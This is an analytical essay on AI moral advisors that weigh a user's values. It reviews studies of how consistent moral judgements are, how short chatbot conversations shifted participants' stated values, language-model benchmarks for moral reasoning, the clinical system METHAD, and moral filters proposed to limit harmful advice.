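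Their practical worry is that a user can update her settings but may not notice that her values have shifted until she has acted on outdated advice. The change can be gradual, as when a rise in hate speech alters how people think about free speech, or sudden, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder.

Liu and colleagues also argue that users have no set of true values to enter. They say people construct their values as they need them, from the situation and the options in front of them, and are never free of the biases that would distort what they enter. An advisor could be defended as a way to correct this inconsistency, but Liu and colleagues answer that the variation is often useful because people have to respond to new social situations. For example, people weigh intentions and consequences differently when they blame someone than when they praise someone, and Liu and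 colleagues think this is because blame and praise do different jobs. Advice that treated the two alike would not suit how people live together.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because a person can judge two situations differently without changing her values if different things are at stake. Someone who tells a friend a hard truth in private but keeps quiet about it at the friend's wedding may care about honesty and kindness just as much on both days. An advisor with fixed weights could recommend both choices if it scored the options properly. A more serious problem for the advisor would be people giving different answers to exactly the same question.

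### Asking the same question again

People sometimes change their answers when they face the same moral choice again, though usually they don't. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people chose the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies answered all six pairs consistently. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people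 to save others.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. People in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. They took longer over unusual answers to controversial pairs, on average 11 to 14 seconds instead of 9 or 10. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions each, and found that answers changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some switching even with constant weights, so these changes alone do not show that anybody's values changed. But the researchers also calculated a separate set of weights for each session, and found that the sets agreed slightly less the further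 apart the sessions were, which pure chance would not produce. The correlation between agreement and time apart was weak (-0.12), so most people's weights probably drift only a little over a couple of weeks.

Some people changed their answers more than others. Keswani and colleagues trained software on some of each person's answers and tested how well it predicted the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. Its predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse over time.

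Such changes are hard for an advisor to interpret. Many of the more consistent people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The advisor should use their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier ones if they had become tired and stopped reading the other features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. But people's accounts are not fully reliable either, since those who answered most consistently used few features but tended to report that more had mattered.

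These were lay people judging strangers on a screen, and the sessions were days apart. Someone deciding about her own friend might judge more consistently because she knows the situation, or less consistently because she is upset. Judgments could also change much more over several years. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), based on interviews with lay people about the same kind of kidney decisions, also questions the assumption that people have stable and well-defined moral preferences.

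The results are less damaging for an advisor than Liu and colleagues' objection suggests, at least in the short term. People are very consistent about easy cases and fairly consistent about hard ones. The advisor could even use the inconsistency by asking the same questions on several days and turning the spread of answers into a range for each weight, so the user would not have to guess the ranges herself. However, people mostly want advice about close decisions, where their answers vary most.

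### Inferring values from a person's own records

Giubilini and Savulescu later accepted much of the objection. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), they and three co-authors wrote that earlier proposals, including their own, wrongly assume that personal morality is static. They give the example of an environmentalist deciding whether to fly home to see her family. She may not know which value matters more to her until she has decided, and the decision may shape what she values afterwards.

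Their remedy is iSAGE, a language model trained further on material about one person. The user chooses the material, which could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. She could also connect her calendar, email, bank account or fitness tracker. The system would tell her that someone with her past choices seems to put one value above another and would therefore probably choose a certain option now. It would also give its confidence and the basis for its answer. It could consult a model of somebody she admires, such as a favourite philosopher.

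The values in such a system are spread through the model and the records behind it, so the user has no short list of numbers to check. She would have to rely on the model's explanations of its advice, which might not match how it produced the advice.

Giubilini and colleagues describe a user named Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE could detect that she is visiting her parents less often and suggest a video call before her next trip. It could also observe that family has become less important to her over the past year compared with her career.

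The first response treats the missed visits as a failure to live by her values, and the second as a change in those values. As with weights learned from behaviour, only Alex can say which is right, and Giubilini and colleagues want iSAGE to show her the pattern and let her decide. That is sensible, but it means her values come from her own reflection, which the model only prompts.

Proponents of a system that infers a user's values from personal records admit that nobody has tested it as a source of moral guidance, and in 2024 they called its feasibility uncertain. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the greater doubt now is whether these records reveal what a person values. People write social media posts for an audience, and much of what they do depends on money, health and other people's demands.

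Giubilini and colleagues list several other risks. The records would be very sensitive, so they suggest running the model on the user's own device or on secure, dedicated computers. A committed environmentalist who learned how far she fell short of her values might give up on the cause. Users might also focus only on the parts of their lives that software can measure, or become the people the model predicted they would be.

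### How a conversation can shift the answers

A chatbot could carry out most of these methods in conversation, which most people would find easier than filling out a form. However, Rahman and colleagues found that a short conversation can change what people say they value, even when the chatbot does not try to persuade them.

In the study, 200 American adults each received three real dilemmas from Reddit that set personal interests against social ones. In one, the writer is deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, but their partner prefers the city where they live now. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half the household rent and does most of the caring for a disabled sibling has signed a tenancy agreement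 for a home two hours away. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person concerned, then completed a different third of the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire.

Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The remaining 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action, settle the dilemma or advocate any values. The instructions did not name any values. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, and participants then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

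The researchers took each person's average rating for the portraits with a personal focus and subtracted her average for those with a social focus. All four groups started below zero, on the social side. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups moved to the personal side.

| Chatbot | Shift relative to the control group (rating points) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
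| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size d is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores, so the ChatGPT group moved by about half the usual spread between people. Most of the change was in self-enhancement. People rated achievement and power as more like them, but their unadjusted ratings for caring about others hardly fell.

By the third dilemma, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared, ranging from -0.06 to 0.08. The chatbot groups had moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group had risen by another 0.11. That rise accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing, so the chatbot groups had not entirely returned to where they began.

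Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote, but their advice did not become more alike. They rated all three chatbots favourably, and Rahman and colleagues could not predict from those ratings whose values would shift. A user therefore could not reliably tell from her impression of a chatbot whether it had influenced her.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect it reflects the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which other researchers have found in the output of commercial chatbots, but they did not test this. The chatbot groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so the extra thinking may have contributed. All the participants were Americans advising strangers, and people discussing their own dilemmas might shift more or less.

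The shift did not last until the next task, and on average it was in much the same direction for all three chatbots. This makes it less likely that the participants had thought harder and discovered what they really valued, as a defender of conversational advisors could say. That explanation is still possible, but a real discovery should probably have lasted, and people who had thought things through for themselves would be unlikely to nearly all discover the same thing.

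An advisor that interviews a user, sets her weights and makes a recommendation in one sitting would measure her values just when the conversation had shifted them. If it stored those weights, a shift that faded within the hour could affect the advice she gets for months. A change of 0.3 or 0.4 on a six-point scale would probably not alter a clear recommendation, but it could reverse a close one. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay. An advisor could easily do this by giving the user a short questionnaire before the first chat and another a few days later, and asking her about any weight that had changed.

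### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues developed the moral graph to decide how a language model should respond to the public. The method does not use a general ranking of values, and it could be adapted for a single user.

A chatbot first interviews people about a specific request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. If someone answers with a slogan such as "pro-choice", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It keeps only the things they consider part of living well and leaves out those that were merely a means to an end. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open is only practical, but whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects something they value. The chatbot records the result on a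 "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what to pay attention to, which makes the card much more specific than a word like "honesty".

Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. A value counts as wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. This might be because it captures what was really important about the other value, or because it balances that value against other concerns. For example, a parent might start out valuing obedience and later come to value helping a child understand why rules matter, which includes what was good about obedience. The system stores each judgement as a context and two cards, with a link from the less wise value to the wiser one, and these links form the graph.

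Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. In the abortion case, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had marked them as experts. These results show that people found the process acceptable, but not that it found the wisest values.

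The main attraction for a personal advisor is that the user would not need one ranking for her whole life. She could put loyalty first when a friend is ill and fairness first when he is padding his expenses, and the system would not treat this as inconsistent. It also allows for change, because a new link can be added when she learns something.

However, a graph has no weights, so the system would have to ask further questions before it could calculate the weighted sum. A graph also works best when one value absorbs another. In the expense case, fairness does not include what is good about friendship, and the user may think neither is wiser. She would also have to compare values in a great many contexts. The system could fill the gaps with other people's judgements, as the original method does, but its advice would then rest partly on values she had never endorsed. The chatbot that interviews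 her could also shift her answers, as the chatbots did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, so she should probably repeat the important comparisons on another day.

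## Judging how each option bears on the values

The user weights the values, and the software scores how each option bears on them. Those scores can change the advice as easily as the weights can.

The first user's friend pads his expense claims. The advisor scored reporting him at -0.9 on relationships and told her to talk to him first. If it had scored reporting at -0.2 instead and nothing else had changed, the total for reporting would have been 0.72 - 0.40 - 0.14 + 0.50 = 0.68. That is higher than the 0.63 for talking, so the advisor would have told her to report him. Any score above about -0.27 would have led to the same recommendation.

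Choosing between -0.9 and -0.2 partly requires predicting whether the friend would find out who reported him and whether he would forgive her. But it also depends on what friendship requires. Someone who thinks friends should protect each other might see reporting as a betrayal even if the friend never found out, while someone who thinks friendship depends on honesty might see little wrong with it. Both could give relationships a weight of 0.7, so when the software picked a score, its score would have to reflect one view of friendship over the other.

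Some evidence suggests that judging how each option bears on the values matters more than the weights. *The four principles*, a study from 2012, measured the weight people gave to principles of medical ethics in the abstract. They gave not harming patients about twice the weight of autonomy, justice or telling the truth. But these weights did not predict what the same people chose in specific scenarios, perhaps because the details of a situation mattered more. The researchers admit that their scenarios may not have set the principles against each other clearly enough.

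### From a dilemma to a score

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, set out the steps that a moral assistant would have to take:

1. List the options. From a description of the situation, q, the system works out the set of relevant actions, A.
2. Predict the consequences, c, of each action.
3. Turn each abstract value, v, into a rule, p, for this situation. They write this as ψ(q, v) = p. Some values are irrelevant to a situation and produce no rule.
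4. Test each consequence against each rule. The result, E(p, c), is 1 if the consequence satisfies the rule and 0 if it contradicts it.

In the expense case, the system might predict that the friend would lose his job if reported. It might derive the rule "don't go behind a friend's back" from the value of relationships, and reporting him would break that rule.

The third step is the hardest. The system starts from the assumption that the user is loyal to her friend and has to find a rule that would make her so if she followed it. Galatolo and colleagues call this abduction, which means reasoning from a fact back to something that would imply it. The fourth step only requires deduction, since the system already has a rule and a consequence and checks whether they fit. In the third step, many rules would work, such as keeping his secret, warning him before anyone else finds out, or stopping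 him before he ruins his career. The word "loyalty" does not determine which to choose. A fixed rulebook would not help much either, because on the view Galatolo and colleagues adopt, no moral rule holds in every situation.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. Clara discovers that her father runs a financial scam that preys on elderly people, and she must decide whether to confront him or stay silent. An OpenAI model took the value of loyalty and derived the rule that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice and accountability. A human judge gave this derivation 1 out of 4, the lowest mark. If a value-ranking advisor made such a mistake, then the more Clara cared about loyalty, the more strongly it would advise her to confront her father.

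Lara and Deckers doubt that computers can notice what matters in a new situation. They imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some animals on an island that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. Geoff can change his mind about eating them if they turn out to communicate with him. A computer, they argue, relies on parameters specified in advance and lacks the emotional sensitivity to see that these animals are different. This is a good objection to a program that accepts only a fixed set of inputs, but it is weaker against a language model, which can take account of any fact the user describes. A language model would be unlikely to overlook a report that the animals communicate, though no system can score a fact that the user leaves out.

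The framework also lacks some of what a value-ranking advisor needs. Galatolo and colleagues want the values to come from the relevant moral authorities, partly because an assistant that applied only a user's own principles could become an echo chamber, and they assign those values no weights. Their test gives only 1 or 0, while the 2015 advisor needs a measure of how badly an option compromises a value. If the advisor rounded every positive score in the first user's table to 1 and every negative score to -1, talking to the friend would score 2.9 and reporting him -0.1, because talking's slight merits would count as much as reporting's great ones.

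### Testing the last two steps

Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark called AMAeval to test how well language models derive and apply rules. They assumed that models could already list options and predict consequences, so they did not test those steps.

Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to write 40 scenarios and to derive a rule in each from five values: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For half the scenarios, the models also wrote 1,090 short arguments, half for and half against, about whether the consequences of an action satisfied a rule. The set therefore contained many plausible but wrong arguments.

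Judges from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or above, rated each derivation from 1 to 4 or marked the value as irrelevant, and marked each argument as correct or incorrect. Their agreement was 0.68 for the derivations and 0.70 for the arguments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is reasonable agreement, but the answer key still depends partly on the judges' opinions. Of the 165 derivations in which the value was relevant, 48 were rated only 1 or 2.

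Galatolo and colleagues first had the models under test mark this reasoning, then compared the models' marks with the judges'. Next, the models wrote their own reasoning, and a smaller model trained on the judges' marks assessed it. For four of the 18 models, the table gives the share of their own reasoning that passed.

| Model | Deriving a rule | Applying a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 98% |
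| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 90% |

All but one of the 18 models were better at applying rules than at deriving them. The exception, a very small Llama model, was bad at both. The exact percentages are less reliable than this overall pattern, because the marking model was right only about 75 per cent of the time on examples it had not seen.

The overall score combines both parts:

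AMA = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × Acc - 10 × (MAE / 1.5)

F1 measures how well a model's marks matched the judges', with allowance for the rarer marks, and Acc is the share of the model's own reasoning that passed. Both are averages over deriving and applying. MAE is the average gap between the model's marks for derivations and the judges'. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest score, 62.19, which combines an F1 of 52.2, an Acc of 83.4 and a penalty of 5.6, so it is not the percentage of the time that the model was right.

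The study is also weak evidence of what AI can do now, because Galatolo and colleagues tested only open models from 2024 and early 2025. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because the models' thinking often resembled a stream of consciousness. Today's models are far more capable and would probably score much higher. The gap between deriving and applying may last longer, since a more capable model still has to decide what loyalty requires, and people disagree about that.

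### How steady newer models are

More recent tests suggest that a model's judgements about values can depend on things that should not matter. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating a different value, and asked which was morally worse. If a model judges disloyalty worse than desecrating a holy place, and desecration worse than cruelty, it should also judge disloyalty worse than cruelty. If it instead judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, no ranking of the three can explain its choices.

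Each of the five models faced 12 sets of choices, and in 36 of the 60 sets the choices fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12. But when the researchers presented the same pairs in reverse order, the result changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, but its result still changed in three out of six. In one set, the value whose violation Grok had judged most serious fell to second from last when the order was reversed. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, so a designer who looked only at averages would have missed these inconsistencies.

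Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and took each answer from the probabilities of the model's first word, so a model that reasons before answering may be more consistent. People are also sensitive to the order of options. An advisor could easily score the options in both orders and, if the scores differed, show the user a range, as it might for a weight she was unsure of.

Models also confuse similar values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), models asked which of Schwartz's values a text expressed ranked the right one first 68 per cent of the time and in their top three 89 per cent. They tended to mistake universalism (concern for all people and for nature) for benevolence (concern for people one knows). This would hardly affect a user who gave the two similar weights, but it could mislead someone who cares much more about strangers than most people do.

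A scoring model may overlook some values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their judgements of 1,618 real dilemmas from Reddit. The models' ten most-mentioned values made up 82 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35 per cent of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. These were older models, but the finding is a reason to make an advisor score every value on the user's list separately, so that it cannot skip those it would rarely mention.

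### Whether models follow the user's weights

A designer could also skip the scores, give a language model the user's weights, and ask it what the user should do. This only works if the model follows the weights.

Models are good at putting one value first when instructed to. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to favour each of ten values in turn. The chosen value rose to first place in all 20 cases, even when it was one the models normally ranked low, such as power or hedonism. But taking a stakeholder's point of view also shifted the values models expressed, in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This is a concern for an advisor that has only the user's account of a situation.

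Following degrees of a value is harder. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested whether models could express a value at four levels (-2, -1, +1 and +2) and found that some models responded strongly and others weakly. Each level was also relative to the range of that value, so +2 for fairness need not be as strong as +2 for loyalty. A user who weights fairness at 0.9 and relationships at 0.7 is comparing the two on one scale, which is a different task for a model.

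Models also judge less accurately when a long profile includes values irrelevant to the question. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, built 288 imaginary users by combining sets of values from the World Values Survey with preferences about style, such as warm or concise answers. Six models then had to choose which of two responses suited a given user. With no information about the user, the best model was right 42 per cent of the time. With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values, it was right about 75 per cent of the time. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99 per cent, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly when given just those statements. When values and style pointed to different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched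 the user's preferred style.

These results favour a short list of weights over a long personal record, at least for models of that generation. With a long record, someone who loves concise answers might get the advice that was best phrased.

Russo and colleagues came closest to testing weights. They gave models profiles of a few values, with weights that added up to 1, drawn from the values people had mentioned when judging similar dilemmas. The gap between the share of models and the share of people who found an action acceptable fell from 22 percentage points to 8. Where people disagreed most, it fell from 31 to 5. But this shows only that a varied set of profiles can reproduce the spread of opinion in a group. A model could match the group well and still give many individuals advice that doesn't fit their own weights.

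The safest design is probably to have the language model supply only the scores and let an ordinary program multiply them by the weights. The program would follow the weights exactly, and the user could inspect each score. Hiding the weights from the model while it scores would also help, because it could not then skew the scores toward the option the user seems likely to prefer.

### Watching the setting and the user

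Savulescu and Maslen wanted the system to do more than score options when asked. Klincewicz describes four parts. An environment monitor supplies morally relevant facts about the user's surroundings, and a prompter alerts her to situations that call for moral care. An adviser recommends what to do, and an observer records what she does.

The prompter might remind someone making a decision about fairness to ignore people's gender where possible. The adviser would also consider the user's physical state. Savulescu and Maslen mention that lack of sleep and high testosterone make people more likely to choose whatever maximises overall benefit. The adviser could therefore warn a tired user that her view of its advice might not match her more enduring principles.

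Klincewicz doubts that any of this would change much. People who already care about gender bias do not need the reminder, and others will ignore it. A person who grew up meeting challenges with violence might take a warning about rising anger as a signal to get ready for a fight. The tired user's judgement might also be right, in which case the warning would do harm.

These objections overlook the people the advisor is mainly for, who care about bias but forget about it when they are busy. Klincewicz accepts that John, who failed to report a police officer's abuse of a Chinese person, might act differently after a prompt if his prejudice were unconscious. The point about tiredness is harder to answer, because the user can learn from a warning that her judgement has changed, but not which of her two judgements is better.

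The user would lose a lot of privacy. To give these warnings, the system would need to track her sleep, hormones, signs of anger, location and activities. The observer would add a record of how often she failed to live up to her own values, which an employer or a hostile lawyer would want. Other people would lose privacy too. In Klincewicz's example, John learns from the environment monitor that the person the officer is abusing is Chinese. To detect this, the monitor would have to watch strangers and classify them by ethnicity without their consent.

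For most decisions, the software could simply ask users about their state instead of having them wear a sensor. Before advising the first user about her friend, it could ask whether she had slept badly or was angry with him. She might not answer accurately, since angry people often think they are being reasonable.

### Systems that already weigh values

Researchers and ethicists have built or begun several systems that weigh moral considerations explicitly. Santa Clara University's *A practical tool for thinking through tough choices* describes the Markkula Center's app, which is for anyone with a difficult decision. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, which advises on medical treatment. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a method for deciding who should get a donated kidney. The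 three projects divide the work between person and machine in different ways.

| System | Source of the scores | Source of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 advisor | Software | User | Recommended option |
| Markkula app | User | User | Rating of up to 100 for each option |
| METHAD | Staff or patient, who enter the facts of the case | Software, from past cases | Number from 0 (against treatment) to 1 (for it) |
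| Kidney method | Facts about each patient | Software, from the user's choices | Prediction of whom the user would choose |

Users of the Markkula app list the people with a stake in the decision, score an option on the app's five criteria, including utility and virtue, and weight the criteria to get a total. They then repeat the process for other options. The Chronicle of Higher Education called the app "a pocket Socrates" because it asks more questions than it answers. The app only does the arithmetic, so any misjudgment about what a value such as friendship requires comes from the user, and the app cannot correct it.

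The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethics App 5 Year Anniv* reports that the app launched in April 2014, has had over a million views, and has versions in English, French and Spanish. NSPE, an American society of professional engineers, mentions good feedback from a professor who used the app with engineering students in Thailand. These reports suggest that people find the app useful, but they don't show whether it improves decisions.

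METHAD, a clinical algorithm, takes 20 inputs about a case, including how the treatment would probably affect the length and quality of the patient's life, how much risk the patient accepts, whether the patient can make decisions, and how well any written instructions apply. The software feeds these into a network of 21 nodes, some of which stand for principles such as autonomy and doing good. Each node adds up the weighted values of the nodes that feed into it and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The software repeats this until the numbers settle.

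Meier and colleagues used software to derive the weights from 69 cases in books on medical ethics. Each case came with either the book's preferred solution or the team's own ethicists' view of what a committee would decide. The software began with random sets of weights, kept and combined the sets whose results came closest to these solutions, and made occasional random changes. The researchers left out justice, the fourth standard principle of medical ethics, because countries and theorists disagree about how to share out medical resources.

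In one case, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects, although the treatment is working well. METHAD recommended continuing, as the ethicists did. For a wider test, Meier and colleagues repeatedly trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. Its recommendations matched the solutions in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the new ones. For new cases about futile treatment, the figure was 60 per cent.

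When competent patients refused life-saving treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses refusing blood transfusions, METHAD at first scored treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 too high, because a large medical benefit outweighed their autonomy. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive. A floor for autonomy would have addressed the error more directly.

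Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, think METHAD could make decisions more transparent, but doubt it could make them more accurate. A committee that rejected its advice could see which weight it disagreed with and explain why. Software can learn to find cancer in scans better than doctors because later tests show who had cancer. METHAD learns only from the verdicts of ethicists and committees, so at best it can match them. It may also fail on very hard cases, because the trade-offs that are right in textbook cases may not be right there. One such case is deciding whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

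The same problem affects any advisor that learns its scores from human judgements. Nobody can check later whether reporting the friend deserved a score of -0.9 for relationships, though the user could check whether the friendship survived.

METHAD seems to have remained a prototype. Meier and colleagues suggested using it for teaching and informal guidance, and did not intend anyone to use it unsupervised. IEAI's project page, *METHAD*, lists a website and several publications as the project's output. A 2025 article, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, still describes a system trained on 69 cases.

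Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg begin with a surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. Their method starts by asking the public and medical staff which facts about patients should count in that decision. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants.

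People seem to be better at saying which features matter than how much they matter. Researchers therefore ask them to choose between two patients at a time, or flip a coin, and software learns a model of each person's choices. The model leaves out features that people agree should not count, and the researchers also hope to correct for ignorance and confusion. A surgeon could then compare her choice with the one the model predicts she would make when rested and well informed. She would still make the decision herself, but a match could make her more confident, and a mismatch would give her a reason to think again or ask a colleague.

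Scoring is much easier here than in the expense case because the features are mostly facts, such as age or time on the waiting list. Even so, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reject the idea that each feature has a simple weight. Having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Many of the facts are also only probabilities, since nobody knows exactly how long a patient will live.

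In 2021 they described the project as preliminary. Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al. have since studied the same kind of choice, and the inconsistency they found would make the model least certain about hard cases. Hospitals already use algorithms to match kidneys with patients, but these mostly use medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time, and do not model the surgeon's moral judgement.

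## Limits on the values a user may enter

The kidney method leaves out race, religion and wealth, whatever the surgeon thinks of them. A general moral advisor needs similar limits on every subject it covers, so its designers must decide which values to refuse. Giubilini and Savulescu approach this problem by imagining a perfect judge.

### Firth's ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth described this judge, the ideal observer, in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. The table compares the observer's six characteristics with those of the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose.

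| Characteristic | Firth's observer | The advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that bear on the user's values |
| Omnipercipient | Can picture and use all those facts at once | Uses the relevant facts together, as people rarely can |
| Disinterested | Has no particular interests | Favours nobody unless the user tells it to |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotions | Has no emotions, but can advise on them |
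| Consistent | Always reacts to the same case in the same way | Gives the same advice for the same values and facts |
| Normal | Otherwise resembles an average person | Is not a person, though its user is |

The advisor is therefore as dispassionate and consistent as Firth's observer, and disinterested by default, but it does not know everything and is not a person. Consistency is hard for a language model to achieve. Wasson and colleagues often found that models changed their verdicts when the same options were reordered.

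The ideal observer knows only non-moral facts because the theory would otherwise be circular. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, points out that defining a right act as one approved by a being who already knows which acts are right would tell us nothing. Even so, the observer has extraordinary powers. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of it "will be a partial description of God". Critics objected that no human could fit the description. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this but think that a person using the right software could come closer.

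According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), other critics find it implausible that anyone should trust the moral judgement of a being with no feelings or interests, because such a being sounds merely indifferent. Firth's defenders could add compassion and wisdom to the observer's description, but a wise observer is roughly one who judges correctly, so the theory would again become circular.

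The advisor avoids this difficulty because nobody is using it to define right and wrong. A user who thinks compassion matters can enter it as a value. Giubilini and Savulescu add that the advisor could recommend emotions, such as anger at a serious injustice. They also argue that software could perform some functions of emotions, such as drawing attention to the morally important features of a situation. They admit that it cannot supply the feeling of approval that, on some views, is part of accepting a moral judgement.

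### What "you ought" means

Giubilini and Savulescu's biggest change to Firth's observer is that their advisor is not "absolute". Its advice starts from the user's principles, whereas the observer's verdicts do not depend on who is asking. The advice "you ought to go to that restaurant" is therefore short for "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant".

Suppose a steakhouse pays its staff unusually well. The advisor recommends that a vegan avoid it and that a user who cares only about fair wages eat there. Firth's theory would normally allow only one correct verdict on the restaurant, although Taliaferro notes that some versions let ideal observers disagree. By the advisor's standard, both recommendations are correct, because each follows from the principles of the user who receives it.

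Giubilini and Savulescu make this change partly to respect users' autonomy as moral judges. It also has a practical purpose, since software cannot collect every fact and needs a way to select the relevant ones.

The drawback is that a statement of this form can be true whatever the principles are, even if someone's principle is to make other people suffer. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the advisor would work equally well for a saint or a psychopath, and that a user could tell it to put his own interests first. Many people would not call the resulting advice moral, but the advisor would still be working properly. Surprising advice might lead a user to reconsider his principles, but only if he already wanted to be moral to some extent.

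The objection becomes more serious as the software improves. The advisor is meant to make up for missing facts, inconsistency and weak will, but these failings hold back cruel people as well as kind ones. With a well-informed assistant to remind him, a spiteful man may carry out a plan to ruin his neighbour that he would otherwise have kept putting off.

### Moral filters

Giubilini and Savulescu propose adding moral filters. A group of moral experts would agree on some basic principles, and programmers would build these principles into every version of the advisor. Within those limits, users could be liberal, conservative, religious, utilitarian or some mixture.

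The limits are modeled on liberal societies, which enforce respect for others, tolerance and the protection of life, even against people who reject those principles. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that enforcing these principles does not require first deciding whether morality is relative, because people with different moral views need some common rules to live together.

Designers can filter the values a user enters or the acts the advisor recommends. The 2015 list already partly filters values. It contains no cruel values and its lowest weight is 0, so a user can ignore harm to others but cannot ask for it. Ignoring harm may still be enough to produce a harmful recommendation. Suppose a man gives family a weight of 1 and everything else 0, and wants his son to have an elderly neighbour's house. Tricking the neighbour into selling it cheaply scores 0.9 on family and -0.9 on not harming. If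 the designers required a weight of at least 0.2 on not harming and he chose the minimum, the trick would still score 0.90 - 0.18 = 0.72.

To stop this, the designers would need to filter the acts the advisor recommends. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of an advisor that never recommends killing or stealing. But the son would pay for the house, so a simple rule against stealing might not cover the trick. The designers would also need a rule against fraud, and probably many more.

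Giubilini and Savulescu admit that filters will sometimes give the wrong answer. It may be right, for example, to kill in defence of others or to steal to save someone from starvation. They argue that such cases are very rare and that an advisor can be useful without handling them. As long as users know about the limits and remain free to ignore the advice, they will be no worse off than without an advisor.

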